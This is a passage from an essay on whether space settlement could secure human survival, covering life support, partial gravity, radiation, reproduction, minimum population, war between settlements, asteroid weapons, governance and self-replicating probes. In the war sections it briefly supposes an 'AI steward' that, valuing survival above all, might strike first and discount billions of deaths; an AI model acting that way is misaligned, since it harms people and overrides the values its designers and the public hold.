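Later designers have done better with smaller systems that rely more on machinery. In the Chinese experiment Lunar Palace 365, crews lived in a sealed habitat for 370 days and recovered all their oxygen and water and 98.2 percent of materials overall. This is strong evidence that people can recycle air and water for a year, but little evidence that they could replace the recycling machinery. Mars-500 tested isolation by keeping six men in a mock spacecraft for 520 days. The men's sleep and behavior varied widely, and a few selected volunteers cannot show how a town with children and old people would cope.

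Successive crews have occupied the International Space Station continuously for 25 years. They have shown that people can live in orbit, maintain a complex habitat and recover about 98 percent of the water they collect. But they have received food, spare parts and advice from Earth throughout, and nobody has been born or grown old on the station, so its record does not show that a settlement could survive without Earth.

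### Gravity and radiation

Mars has 38 percent of Earth's gravity and the Moon about 17 percent. The long-term effects of partial gravity on people are unknown, because only the Apollo astronauts have lived in it, and they spent just a few days on the Moon. Weightlessness is better studied. In one study, nine of 17 astronauts had not fully regained bone density in the shin a year after returning to Earth. In another, six of 11 had stagnant or reversed blood flow in a neck vein after about 50 days in orbit, and one developed a clot.

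The best evidence on partial gravity comes from mice. *Do we have the muscle for Mars?* (University of Rhode Island, 2026) describes an experiment that sent 24 mice to the space station for 28 days. Researchers used a centrifuge to compare weightlessness with 0.33, 0.67 and 1 g (Earth's gravity). The 1 g mice also experienced launch, radiation and life in a cage aboard the station, so differences between the groups are more likely to come from gravity.

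Tsuji, Fujita and colleagues (2026) reported in *0.33g mitigates muscle atrophy while 0.67g preserves muscle function* that mice at 0.33 g lost less muscle than weightless mice, but only those at 0.67 g or above kept normal muscle function and the usual mix of muscle fibers. *Artificial gravity during spaceflight prevents gait and performance deficits* reports that after returning to Earth, weightless mice could not walk in a straight line, and only half of those kept at 0.33 g could.

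The University of Tsukuba slightly overstates the result when it describes 0.67 g as the minimum needed to maintain muscle mass and function. The researchers tested nothing between 0.33 and 0.67 g, so the true threshold could be anywhere in that range, and Mars's gravity is near the lower end of it. The month-long flight averaged six mice per group, all young adult males according to Starlust's *Space mice offer insights*. The result is a reason to worry about muscle loss on Mars, but it cannot establish what gravity people need for a lifetime.

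The Moon looks worse. In earlier experiments at lunar gravity, mice kept the mass of a leg muscle, but its fibers changed type. After less than four weeks, their thigh bones had nearly 30 percent less spongy bone than those of mice on the ground.

Settlers could create stronger gravity by spinning their homes. At two turns a minute, a habitat in open space needs a radius of 224 meters to produce 1 g. Two modules joined by long cables could provide that radius. At the same rate, a centrifuge on Mars would need a radius of about 207 meters and floors tilted by 68 degrees. Neither requires new physics, but nobody has lived for long in a spinning habitat in space.

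Engineers have a clearer answer for radiation. Instruments traveling with the Curiosity rover measured about 1.84 millisieverts a day on the way to Mars and 0.64 on the surface. (A sievert measures radiation dose, weighted for biological harm.) A round trip with 180 days of travel each way and 500 days on Mars comes to about 0.98 sieverts. NASA limits an astronaut's career dose to 0.6 sieverts but calculates that dose differently, so the comparison is rough.

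A permanent resident would spend far longer on Mars, where the unshielded dose is 232 millisieverts a year, roughly a hundred times the average natural dose on Earth. Thin shielding can increase the dose, because cosmic rays striking it release showers of other particles. In one model, a layer equal to about 10 centimeters of rock raises the yearly dose to 295 millisieverts. Reducing the dose to 10 millisieverts takes a little over two meters of solid rock, or about four meters of loose soil. Robots moving 100 tonnes a day would need 4.3 years to cover the living and working space of 1,000 people.

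Truthdig's *Humans Will Never Colonize Mars*, a polemic against Musk, claims that biological humans have no scientifically plausible way to settle the planet because of its radiation, low gravity, toxic soil and other hazards. Turyshev's calculations do not support so strong a claim. Settlers could live under several meters of soil for shielding and avoid much of the contamination by growing crops in water instead of Martian soil. But Turyshev chose the yearly dose limit of 10 millisieverts for his design, and it is not an established safe level for children. Even with a home under three meters of rock, a resident could spend only about 270 hours a year outside without exceeding that limit.

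### Pregnancy and childhood

No human has been conceived, carried to term or raised in space. A systematic review found 16 eligible studies of human reproductive health in spaceflight or ground-based simulations, most of them about hormones, menstrual cycles or sperm.

No mammal has completed a full reproductive cycle in space, from conception to having young of its own, but experiments have tested separate steps. Mouse embryos developed for four days on the space station, reaching the stage just before they would implant in the womb. Rats have spent part of a pregnancy in orbit. Freeze-dried mouse sperm stored on the station for almost six years produced healthy offspring on Earth, which suggests that settlers could carry a bank of reproductive cells.

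In a 2026 study, female mice that had spent 42 days in space became pregnant soon after their return, but their daughters had fewer litters, and some reproductive problems persisted in the granddaughters. Turyshev cautions that researchers still have to separate the effects of weightlessness, radiation and the stress of launch and landing. The worry for the insurance claim is that fertility could decline in later generations even after a first generation of apparently normal births.

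Testing whether animals develop alike at different gravity levels would take much larger experiments. Turyshev's illustrative design, which aims to show that they do within a margin chosen beforehand, needs 69 independent animals per group, or 828 for six gravity levels and both sexes, before allowing for deaths and similarities within litters. Researchers would also have to follow several generations, and extra money cannot make the animals mature much faster.

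Some uncertainty would remain when people began having children. If 300 independent births all went without a particular complication, researchers could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its rate was below about 1 percent. The first parents could accept the risk to themselves, but they would also be exposing children who could not consent.

Habitats that spin to produce 1 g would remove one of the main unknowns. Settlers could use them for pregnancy and childhood even if adults spent part of their time in low gravity. This seems the most promising way around the problem, but the settlement's future would then depend on its ability to keep repairing a large rotating machine.

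### How many people

Estimates of the smallest viable population differ widely because they measure different things. *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space journey towards Proxima Centauri b* (2018), by Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi, reports simulations of breeding in which a crew of 98 was enough for a voyage of 6,300 years, provided that its members obeyed strict rules on who could have children, when and with whom. The anthropologist Cameron Smith had earlier recommended 14,000 to 44,000 people for a voyage of about 150 years, and considered a few hundred much too low.

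The basic genetic constraint is inbreeding. In a simple model without newcomers, average inbreeding after G generations is

F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2Nₑ))ᴳ

where Nₑ is the effective population size, meaning the size of an idealized population that would lose genetic diversity at the same rate. It is usually well below the headcount, since some people have no children and others have many. An effective population of 400 reaches inbreeding of about 4.9 percent after 40 generations, or roughly a thousand years. For comparison, the figure for a child of first cousins is 6.25 percent. Keeping inbreeding below 1 percent over the same period takes an effective population of nearly 2,000. Frozen sperm and eggs could reduce the number of people who had to make the trip.

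They would do nothing for the workforce. Jean-Marc Salotti's *Minimum number of settlers for survival on another planet* (2020) compares the working hours that survival requires with the hours settlers have, allowing for the time saved by sharing buildings and tools. He calculates a minimum of 110 people. This is close to Marin and Beluffi's number only by coincidence, since his model counts working hours and theirs tracks family trees.

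Salotti's result depends on how long each task takes, which nobody has measured in a working settlement. Turyshev calculates that keeping one post staffed around the clock takes almost five people, allowing for leave and training. If all 110 settlers worked full time, they could fill about 22 such posts, with nobody left to farm, repair machines or care for children. A group this small also could not easily include a surgeon, a dentist, an obstetrician and a successor for each.

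Making microchips, medicines and precision bearings takes many more kinds of expertise, and Turyshev gives no minimum population for that. He does show that a million people, the number Musk wants on Mars, would need 30 million tonnes of equipment if the amount per person stayed the same, and would have to replace 1.5 million tonnes of it a year.

Automation could greatly reduce the workforce a settlement needs, though people would still have to look after the robots. If 100 robots each need half an hour of human help a day, they take up 50 hours of work a day. At five minutes each, they take up about eight. A capable AI might therefore do more than anything else to reduce the number of people needed for independence, but the settlement would then depend on computing hardware that it might be unable to make.

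A temporary fall in births can harm even a large enough population years later. In another of Turyshev's calculations, births in a town of 1,000 fall by a quarter for five years and then recover. The population hardly changes at first, but 20 years later a quarter fewer people reach adulthood each year, so the town has fewer new workers and parents.

### What SpaceX and NASA are planning

In February 2026, Musk announced that SpaceX would put a "self-growing city" on the Moon ahead of a city on Mars. According to NDTV's *Moon Before Mars?*, he reasoned that rockets can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two days, so engineers could learn from their mistakes much faster than on Mars. He hopes to finish the Moon city within ten years, and work on a Mars city would begin in about five to seven years. He has also said he fears that a catastrophe could stop supply ships from Earth.

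The test behind that fear is the right one, but being close to Earth does not help a settlement pass it. Frequent deliveries from Earth make the Moon a good place to develop equipment, but for a settlement that has to survive alone, the Moon is in some ways harder than Mars. It has weaker gravity and no useful atmosphere to extract nitrogen or carbon dioxide from. At most sites the night lasts about two weeks. Turyshev calculates that supplying 10 megawatts from batteries for that long would take more than 13,000 tonnes of cells, so a city would probably need nuclear power or a site near the poles with more sunlight.

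When Musk made the announcement, SpaceX was aiming for its first uncrewed lunar landing in March 2027. According to Truthdig, the company had earlier planned to send a spacecraft to Mars as soon as 2018, and in 2020 Musk was predicting a human mission there by 2026. Neither flight took place on schedule. Missed dates do not show that a plan is impossible, but they are a reason to give little weight to an estimate of under ten years for something much harder than a landing.

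NASA's immediate goals are more modest, but they have slipped too. Four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II in April 2026. The next mission, Artemis III, was supposed to land, but in February NASA had already changed it to a practice docking in Earth orbit and moved the first landings to Artemis IV and V, as KIOS reported in *NASA redirects Artemis moon mission program, postponing a planned astronaut landing* (2026). By September, Artemis III was about three months late. Sauers (2026) reported in *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028* that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told employees a summer 2027 launch was the "best-case scenario".

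On October 23, NASA was still aiming to land astronauts by the end of 2028, though Isaacman acknowledged a range of challenges, according to Aviation Week's *NASA Updates Human Moon Mission Plans* (2026). Artemis III had no firm launch date, according to Wall's *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* (2026). NASA had also not chosen between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin. SpaceX's design needs more than ten tanker flights to refuel it in orbit, and nobody had demonstrated such refueling when NASA's inspector general reviewed the program in March.

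If the first landing succeeds, two astronauts will spend about a week on the Moon. NASA wants at least one landing a year after that, according to Discover's *Major Changes to NASA's Artemis III and Artemis IV Missions*, and plans to build a base there. Even if NASA keeps to this schedule, the base will depend on Earth for many years.

Turyshev thinks steady funding could plausibly produce lasting outposts on the Moon, supplied from Earth, within 10 to 20 years, along with small production plants and the first serious experiments in controlled gravity. Industry that could replace most of its own equipment would take several more decades, and he gives no date for full independence. Faster rockets and factories could speed up the engineering, but showing that people can raise healthy generations beyond Earth depends on biological experiments that have barely begun.

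## Whether settlements would go to war

A settlement that no longer needed Earth would have less to lose by fighting it. In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney makes the most detailed case against settling space, largely because of the risk of such wars. Torres had made a similar case in the journal *Futures* in 2018, drawing on Deudney's forthcoming book, and restated it for general readers in Nautilus. According to Fenwick's *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* (2022), Deudney writes mainly about Mars and space stations, and seems to think other stars are too far away to be worth planning for. Torres worries more about settlements light-years apart, but the reasoning is much the same.

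Torres's argument begins with settlements growing apart. People on different worlds would develop their own languages, religions and governments. Over long periods they would also evolve differently, and they could change much faster by re-engineering their bodies and brains. Torres expects some populations to stop understanding one another's intentions. Some might even doubt that the others were conscious, and so feel no duty to spare them.

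Torres also thinks that space is too big for a common government to keep the peace. A message sent in 2018 to the star Gliese 581, 20.4 light-years away, arrives in 2038. A police ship that left the same year at a quarter of the speed of light would get there around the end of the century. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people with no common power over them will fight for resources, safety and reputation. Peace might still hold, since democracies rarely fight each other and trading partners have much to lose, but Torres sees no guarantee that settlements would be democracies or would trade.

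Without a common government, each settlement has to guess what the others intend. When one builds defenses, its neighbors may think it is preparing to attack, and arm themselves in response. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even if everybody wants peace.

Finally, the weapons could destroy whole worlds. Torres doubts that the threat of retaliation would deter their use, because with many settlements a victim might not know who had attacked it, and because defenses have often lagged behind new weapons. Even a settlement without malice could strike first out of fear that a neighbor might one day attack.

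Torres concludes that settlement should wait, and "the longer the delay, the better." Deudney would keep humanity on Earth for at least a few centuries. According to Crawford's *Brightening the Skies* (2022), Deudney would still expand space science, the monitoring of arms agreements and protection against asteroids.

*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018) interprets Torres's argument as showing only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, a much weaker claim than that one is likely. The likelihood depends partly on how frightened a settlement must be before it strikes first.

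### When striking first pays

Suppose two settlements can each cripple the other. A settlement loses 100 units if it is struck, but only 20 if it strikes first, which ends the threat for good. If it puts the chance of being attacked at p, it loses 100p on average by waiting, so striking first has the smaller expected loss once p exceeds 20 percent. At 21 percent, it would attack a neighbor that it thought 79 percent likely to leave it alone.

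Each settlement's worry that the other might attack out of fear makes this worse. If a settlement sees a 10 percent chance that its neighbor is hostile, and a 12 percent chance that a peaceful neighbor would attack out of fear, it would put the total chance of attack at about 21 percent. That is enough to justify striking first.

Retaliation changes the calculation. If there is a 60 percent chance that the victim's forces survive and inflict the full 100 in return, striking first costs 20 + 60 = 80, and the threshold rises to 80 percent. With a 10 percent chance that the neighbor is hostile, the chance of a peaceful neighbor panicking would now have to be about 78 percent. In general, a settlement strikes only if

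p > k/L + s

where k is the cost of striking an enemy that cannot hit back, L the loss from being struck, and s the chance of full retaliation.

| Chance of full retaliation | Cost of striking first | Chance of attack above which striking pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20% |
| 30% | 50 | 50% |
| 60% | 80 | 80% |
| 80% or more | 100 or more | never |

If a settlement's existence is at stake, so that the harm from being struck is 1,000 in the formula instead of 100, the threshold without retaliation falls to 2 percent. With a 60 percent chance of equally severe retaliation, it is 62 percent. The more a settlement has to lose, the more peace depends on its neighbor's ability to retaliate. Philosophical Disquisitions notes that people who take drastic precautions against remote catastrophes are also the most likely to attack pre-emptively. An AI steward that put survival above everything else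 might share that tendency.

These losses are invented, and the example leaves out negotiation and the chance to learn more by waiting. It does help to show how real conditions would matter:

- **Warning time** raises the threshold, because a target that sees an attack coming can prepare to retaliate. Missiles on Earth reach other continents in under half an hour, according to Boston Review's *Dark Skies*, while a spacecraft like today's takes months to reach Mars. A weapon traveling 10.5 light-years at a quarter of the speed of light would arrive more than 31 years after the light from its launch. At 99 percent of the speed of light, the warning shrinks to 39 days. A laser, a computer virus or a disease hidden in cargo might give none.
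- **Hidden reserves** raise it too, as missile submarines do on Earth, but only if the other side believes they exist. Hiding weapons can also make a neighbor more suspicious.
- **Dispersal** makes it harder to destroy everything at once. A young settlement living in one pressurized town has little of this protection.
- **Communication delay** can lower the threshold if scattered forces have to wait for orders before they retaliate. It can also raise the estimated chance of attack, because an accused settlement cannot explain itself quickly. Delays within the solar system matter little if the weapons take months to arrive, but between stars an explanation would take years.

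Difficulty identifying the attacker, which worries Torres, would also make retaliation less likely. If the victim's forces have a 60 percent chance of surviving but only a 50 percent chance of knowing whom to hit, the chance of retaliation is 30 percent and the threshold falls from 80 percent to 50 percent. With only Earth and one settlement, there would be far less doubt about who had attacked.

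An early Mars settlement could do little to Earth and would expect overwhelming retaliation, so it would have almost no reason to strike first. Earth would have less to fear from retaliation, so if the settlement acquired a weapon that could do serious harm, Earth might be tempted to attack while it still could. A war in that period would probably destroy the settlement and leave most people on Earth alive.

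### Asteroids as weapons

A settlement that wanted to threaten everyone on Earth might try to use an asteroid as a weapon. Open Forum's *Planet wars* recounts that Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox, in their 1964 book *Islands in Space*, imagined steering one between 2 and 8 kilometers across for use as a "planetoid bomb." They proposed it as the ultimate deterrent at a time when strategists worried that nuclear weapons based on Earth were vulnerable.

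Thirty years later, the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that anyone who could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one toward it. Large impacts are so rare that misuse might be a greater danger than natural impacts.

Rough numbers support their argument. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković's 2019 reply to Torres, gives the traditional estimate for an asteroid impact that causes human extinction as about one in 100 million per year, or one in a million per century. Perfect deflection could remove no more than that, so it would increase the overall risk of extinction if it created a two-in-a-million chance per century of an equally deadly attack. Deflection would also prevent smaller impacts, which are more common and could still kill millions.

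Asteroids are central to Deudney's case. According to Fenwick, Deudney thinks Earth's strong gravity makes it easy to attack and hard to defend. Bleddyn Bowen, a scholar of space warfare, does not accept all of Deudney's arguments but agrees that the ability to control asteroids and comets would pose a significant threat to life on Earth.

Al Globus, a defender of settlement, replies in The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* that asteroids make poor weapons. Delaying a dangerous asteroid by a few minutes is enough to make it miss, because Earth moves its own width in about seven minutes. To make an asteroid hit, an attacker would have to predict its path and the effect of every push very accurately. The attacker might have to begin decades ahead and might wait centuries for a large asteroid to pass near the chosen target. Astronomers watching for natural threats would probably notice the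 change of course in time to reverse it. Nuclear weapons are smaller, easier to aim and easier to hide.

Size is another obstacle. Gottlieb (2023) notes in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* that NASA's DART spacecraft moved a body about 160 meters across. An asteroid 10 kilometers across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, has roughly 240,000 times the volume. Moving something that large would take industry far beyond anything in current plans for the Moon and Mars.

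Globus concedes that an industry that routinely moved asteroids could eventually learn to aim them, though he expects mining companies to process most asteroids where they are. He also concedes that a spy in the organization tracking asteroids might hide a changed orbit, so he suggests having several independent tracking organizations. Gottlieb adds that defenders based around the solar system could reach a threatening asteroid sooner than defenders on Earth, so settlement might reduce the total risk even if it increased deliberate strikes.

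Researchers have recently become less worried about asteroids being used as weapons. In November 2024, a profile on space governance from the career-advice group 80,000 Hours cited Sagan for the view that deliberate asteroid deflection could be the greatest threat to Earth from space this century. By December, 80,000 Hours had revised the profile in response to *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* (SSSB stands for small solar system bodies). Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* recommends more work on weapons of mass destruction that nobody has yet invented. That seems sensible, because a settlement able to move a 10-kilometer asteroid would probably have simpler ways to kill people.

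### Whether distance would keep the peace

Torres's critics doubt that distant settlements would have much to fight about. Philosophical Disquisitions asks why anyone should care what neighbors 200 light-years away are doing if the two societies share no resources and rarely talk. *Critique of A City on Mars*, a response from settlement advocates, argues that distance would restore the time that fast weapons have taken away, making rapid destruction of all life less likely.

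Ćirković gives the fullest version of this reply. He argues that invaders would have to travel for years with only what they could carry, while defenders would have a whole planetary system to supply them. If the defenders were losing, they could destroy anything worth stealing. An aggressor that wanted resources would do better to take one of the billions of undefended stars, and one that wanted converts could send its message by radio.

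These are good reasons to doubt that settlements would try to conquer each other across interstellar space. They apply less to a first strike made out of fear, because an attacker that only wants to destroy its rival doesn't need to land an army or carry anything home. Ćirković also acknowledges that nobody has seriously studied the strategy of interstellar war.

Second, Ćirković argues that aggression, the defense of territory and favoritism toward kin are products of natural selection. Torres expects settlers' descendants to redesign themselves radically, perhaps leaving biology behind, yet assumes they will keep these drives. Minds running on computers and copying themselves at will would have no genes to pass on and much less reason to compete. But neither settlement in the example above is aggressive or wants anything the other has. Redesigned minds could still fear destruction and calculate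 that striking first was safer. Ćirković accepts that differing goals and ideologies can cause conflict, but thinks anyone who expects them to lead to war has to show why.

He also objects that Torres treats very different distances alike. Communication delays of minutes or hours within the solar system are trivial, and delays of years or decades to nearby stars are comparable to those of ancient empires, especially if people live longer. Only much greater distances would have the effects Torres describes. This objection weakens Torres's case against settling Mars but has little effect on Deudney's, which concerns the solar system. Deudney also anticipates the point about distance, arguing that inhabited places in space would be small and far apart, and that a single hydrogen bomb could ruin one.

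As part of his objection to galaxy-destroying weapons, Ćirković also estimates that scattering the Milky Way's stars would take tens of millions of years and the energy contained in more than 3,000 times the Sun's mass. Killing everyone on Earth and Mars would take far less energy and time.

Ćirković's best point may be that genetic engineering and brain implants could also make people very different from one another on Earth, where hostile groups could reach each other far more easily. If diversity leads to war, somebody would have to suppress it on Earth too, a conclusion he finds repugnant. Fenwick makes the related criticism that Deudney says too little about the coercion needed to keep everyone on Earth.

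### Government on more than one planet

Crawford accepts that settlement without common rules would be dangerous, but he thinks institutions could contain the danger. He argues that humanity already needs some form of world government to deal with nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, a view Deudney shared in earlier work. Crawford argues that if people can build such a government, they can extend it to other planets.

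Crawford favors a federation in which members run their own affairs and a common government handles only what they cannot manage separately. New settlements would belong to it from their founding, as new American states joined an existing union, so they would never face Earth as armed rivals. The federation would also guarantee settlers' rights against local tyrants. In the nearer term, he suggests creating a world space agency or giving the United Nations more authority over space, possibly by reviving its dormant Trusteeship Council.

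Deudney replies that people who cannot overcome their rivalries on Earth, where conditions are relatively favorable, are even less likely to do so in space. He also fears that threats from space would push a world government toward tyranny. Crawford's answer to the second worry works only if the federation exists before the settlements do. If companies or rival states establish settlements first, Earth would have to persuade them to join.

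Crawford argues that the solar system is small enough to govern, using Deudney's own idea of effective distance, the time a message takes to arrive. A message reaches Mars in minutes, while one from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787, when the American states drew up their constitution.

Governments also have to move people. Gottlieb cites an estimate by Kevin Kohler, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can hold together if messages take no more than about three months one way and an army no more than about six. Messages to Mars would easily arrive within that limit. An army barely could when the planets are well placed, but reinforcements that missed a launch opportunity might arrive more than two years late. A federation would need police and soldiers already living on Mars, and in a rebellion they might side with the settlers.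 Both messages and armies would take too long to reach even the nearest star.

History supports both sides. Crawford points out that the American states have fought only one major war among themselves, the Civil War, and that South America's wars after independence suggest that union prevented others. But the American states already had a shared sense of identity before they united, which Deudney and Torres expect settlements to lose. Deudney cites the failed attempts to federate the British Empire. Crawford calls this analogy forced, but it is a fair warning. The telegraph had linked Britain to its main colonies by the late nineteenth century, and federation still failed, so quick communication was not enough.

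The record of Europe and its overseas colonies is just as mixed. Long sea voyages did not stop Britain and France from fighting in North America, the Caribbean and India during the Seven Years' War. Deudney expects similar rivalry over new territory in space, even though there would be no native peoples to conquer. Distance made the colonial wars slow and expensive, and it helped the American colonies break away from Britain. It also limited the destruction, since a rebel in Boston had no means of destroying London. Settlers with nuclear weapons or control of large asteroids might not face that limit.

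### The law today and weapons in orbit

The main existing restraint is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Its members may not put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or anywhere else in space. They also may not claim territory on other worlds, or build military bases, test weapons or hold military maneuvers there.

The treaty permits conventional weapons in orbit, ground-based weapons that attack satellites, and nuclear missiles that pass through space on their way to a target. It does not define weapons of mass destruction or mention asteroids, so lawyers could argue about whether a diverted asteroid counts as such a weapon. No agency enforces the treaty, and a member can leave with a year's notice. A settlement that declared independence could claim that it had never agreed to the treaty.

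Military competition in orbit is growing under these rules. According to Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?*, Deudney warned in 2020 that Chinese and Russian programs and the new US Space Force would speed the deployment of space weapons. In March 2025 Michael Guetlein, then the Space Force's second-ranking officer, described five Chinese satellites maneuvering around one another in a controlled way, which he called dogfighting in space. Two months later, President Trump announced Golden Dome, a missile defense system meant to include interceptors in orbit.

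These events support Deudney's view that people will take their rivalries into space, but they are weak evidence about war between settlements because they involve countries on Earth protecting their territory and satellites. Settlers who lived behind thin walls and depended on one another's supplies might be more cautious, as Globus expects.

### Wars that leave survivors

Nobody has measured the probability of war between settlements. Deudney and Torres argue from theory and historical analogy, and so do most of their critics. Globus criticizes Deudney for never quantifying anything, but he gives no probability of war either. He says we cannot know whether preventing settlement would increase or reduce the danger from war, but he still concludes that settlement is clearly better for survival because it leaves more potential survivors.

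A steward whose objective gives heavy weight to human survival would care greatly whether a war left any survivors. Deudney lists six threats from settlement. According to Globus, he rates war and deliberate asteroid attack as catastrophic, one level below existential, and reserves the highest rating for the rise of new human species that might destroy the old one and for unknown dangers from new technology. Fenwick also doubts that a war would kill everyone on all sides, since the victors would presumably still be alive.

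In Turyshev's example, settlement removes 0.63 percentage points of extinction risk over a century. If the chance of war were 10 percent, settlement would still make extinction less likely as long as fewer than about 6 percent of such wars killed everybody. If the chance were 50 percent, the limit would be about 1.3 percent. These limits are slightly too high, because a war that destroyed only the settlement would also remove the refuge.

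To end humanity, a war would have to kill the settlers, which might be easy, and everyone on Earth, which would be much harder. Additional settlements would give people more places to survive but also more possible enemies. The number of pairs of worlds that could fight rises from one with two worlds to 45 with ten. War could therefore become more common as humanity spread, even as it became less likely to kill everyone.

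A steward that cared only about survival might accept this trade-off. It would count a war that killed four billion people as a loss only if the war made extinction more likely later. Most people would want such deaths to count for much more, so a steward's designers would have to explicitly give them weight.

In *Risks of space colonization*, Kovic (2021) lists conflict as one of three sources of risk from settling space. Conflict risks include wars of independence, wars between settlements, settlements founded by extremists, and hostile aliens. Prioritization risks arise when people pursue settlement at the expense of more urgent dangers, or speed up dangerous technology to get there. Aberration risks are unprecedented moral disasters that settlement could cause by accident, such as spreading suffering on a vast scale. Kovic also separates global catastrophes, which cause great suffering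 but do not threaten humanity's existence, from existential ones, which do.

Kovic still considers settlement humanity's best chance of long-term survival. He gives somewhat more weight to suffering than to happiness, and concludes that people have a duty to make settlement as safe as possible, starting with rules for space, though he is not sure they will do so in time.

Gottlieb had earlier defended settling Mars as a protection against extinction. His later work considers suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a far greater scale than anything yet seen on Earth. Settlement would increase total suffering simply by adding people, since every life contains some. Gottlieb therefore counts settlement as a catastrophe only if lives are, on the whole, vastly worse than they would otherwise have been.

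To decide whether such a risk outweighs the benefit of survival, he uses a method from Althaus. A person considers a world in which 100 people suffer extremely and everyone else lives in a utopia, then decides how many happy people it would take to make that world worth creating. Someone who answers one million requires 10,000 happy lives for each miserable one. If they expect the real future to contain only 1,000 happy lives per miserable one, making the future less cruel should matter more to them than making sure it happens.

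For such a person, preventing extinction by settling space could make things worse, even without a war. A steward that gave weight only to survival would not consider that possibility. Gottlieb says that, if pressed, he would say humanity should settle space, but he is not especially confident in the assumptions behind that answer.

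## Whether expansion could get out of control

Some dangers of expansion could begin with a manufacturing fault or one reckless group among thousands, whereas a war between settlements would begin with a decision to fight. Such dangers become more likely as settlements and machines multiply, and nobody could stop them once they began. The clearest case is the self-replicating probe, a machine that travels to new places and builds copies of itself from local material.

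### How a probe multiplies

*Cosmological thinking* (2010) describes a cycle in which a probe flies to a neighboring star, makes several copies of itself from raw materials there and launches them toward the next stars, where each copy does the same. If every probe makes two copies, one probe becomes about 1,000 after ten generations, and the 37th generation outnumbers the 100 billion or so stars in the Galaxy.

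Travel and construction slow expansion down. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) assumes that probes travel at one percent of the speed of light and take 500 years each to build. It finds that they would take 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light-years away, with half of that time spent travelling and half spent on about 40 stops. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) cites an estimate that building millions of probes across the Milky Way would take half a million years if they moved at a tenth of the speed of light. At either pace, expansion would be quick relative to the Galaxy's age of about 10 billion years.

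Very small machines might multiply much faster. *On the interstellar Von Neumann micro self-reproducing probes* (2019) calculates that 100 of them, using material from an interstellar cloud, could become about 6 × 10³³ while crossing roughly 3.3 light-years. The calculation assumes that such a small machine could copy itself from the particles it collects, which nobody knows how to make it do.

Engineers are a long way from building self-replicating probes. According to *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, the only self-replicating hardware in 2020 was self-assembling systems, and a useful replicator would also need considerable computing power and a whole manufacturing base. A probe would have to make everything, including the electronics and seals that a settlement could import. Ellery (2025), though, expects the technology soon in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar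 System*, possibly before the engines to send it to other stars. He works at a center for self-replication research and favors building such probes, partly because the builders would pay only for the first one.

### Copying errors and lost control

In 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that no prudent civilization would build self-replicating probes without restraint. They calculated that if growth stayed exponential, a single probe could turn the entire mass of the Galaxy into copies of itself within 2 million years. Ellery gives their figures as 150 generations and about 10⁴⁷ probes. If the Galaxy's mass were split among that many probes, each would have only a small fraction of a gram, so the figure shows how fast unlimited doubling would use up the available material but little about what real probes would do.

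Sagan and Newman worried that self-replicating probes would mutate. As *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) explains, a copying error might lead probes to destroy their makers' home world, or to ignore every limit on their own reproduction and spread like a cancer. Sagan and Newman thought that any species clever enough to build the probes would foresee this and refrain. Refraining would be sensible, but it is unlikely that every civilization would do so, and a single careless one would be enough to cause the problem.

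Most copying errors would do nothing or produce a machine that didn't work. A dangerous error would disable a limit on copying and leave everything else intact. A probe with that fault would keep copying itself after the others had stopped, and its descendants would inherit the fault, so a very rare error could end up in most of the population. Exploring the whole Galaxy would take about 100 billion copies. If one copy in a trillion had such a fault, the chance of at least one case would be about 10 percent. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would require a rate of one in 10 trillion.

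Self-replicating probes might be able to copy their instructions almost without error. Computers already copy enormous amounts of data, and *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* notes that the rate of uncorrected errors is negligible. Hardware is harder to copy accurately, because a worn tool can make a bad part from perfect instructions. Ellery proposes controlling this with precise measurement and calibration. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) adds that engineers would design the probes with foresight, which biological evolution lacks.

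Ellery also proposes a cap on the number of generations, like the Hayflick limit on how often a human cell can divide. With two copies per probe and a cap of 20 generations, the total could never exceed about 2 million. If the stops were five light-years apart, no probe would get more than 100 light-years from home. But an error could disable the cap too. If each probe had three independent caps, and each cap failed in one copy in 10,000, all three would fail together in only one copy in a trillion. Failures could still accumulate one at a time over many generations, unless every probe checked and repaired all three caps before copying them.

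A shutdown order sent by radio is another safeguard. It would reach slow probes 200 light-years away in 200 years, while each cycle of travel and construction takes them about 1,000. But news of a fault would first take 200 years to reach home, and by then the builders might have died out or lost the codes. A more serious problem is that the order works only on probes that still respond to it. If the fault had damaged the receiver, the order would switch off the working probes and leave the faulty ones with all the raw material.

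Self-replicating probes might stop spreading without anyone intervening. Copying errors could build up until the probes no longer functioned, which *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* calls an error catastrophe. The same paper questions whether builders would want probes that reproduce forever, because results from distant stars would arrive too late to interest them. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) argues that probes would face as many threats to their survival as living species do, and might find it just as hard to spread widely. These are reasons to doubt that probes would fill the Galaxy, but they offer limited protection. Ellery notes that expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail. The error correction that prevents dangerous mutations would also prevent an error catastrophe.

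Mutant probes might also prey on other probes for their materials. According to *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, they would probably have trouble catching explorers that are always moving outward at the same top speed. Settlements stay in place, so they would be much easier to find. Because of risks like these, Ivliev expects a strategic AI to allow only slow replication that it can audit.

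### Dangers that could cross a galaxy

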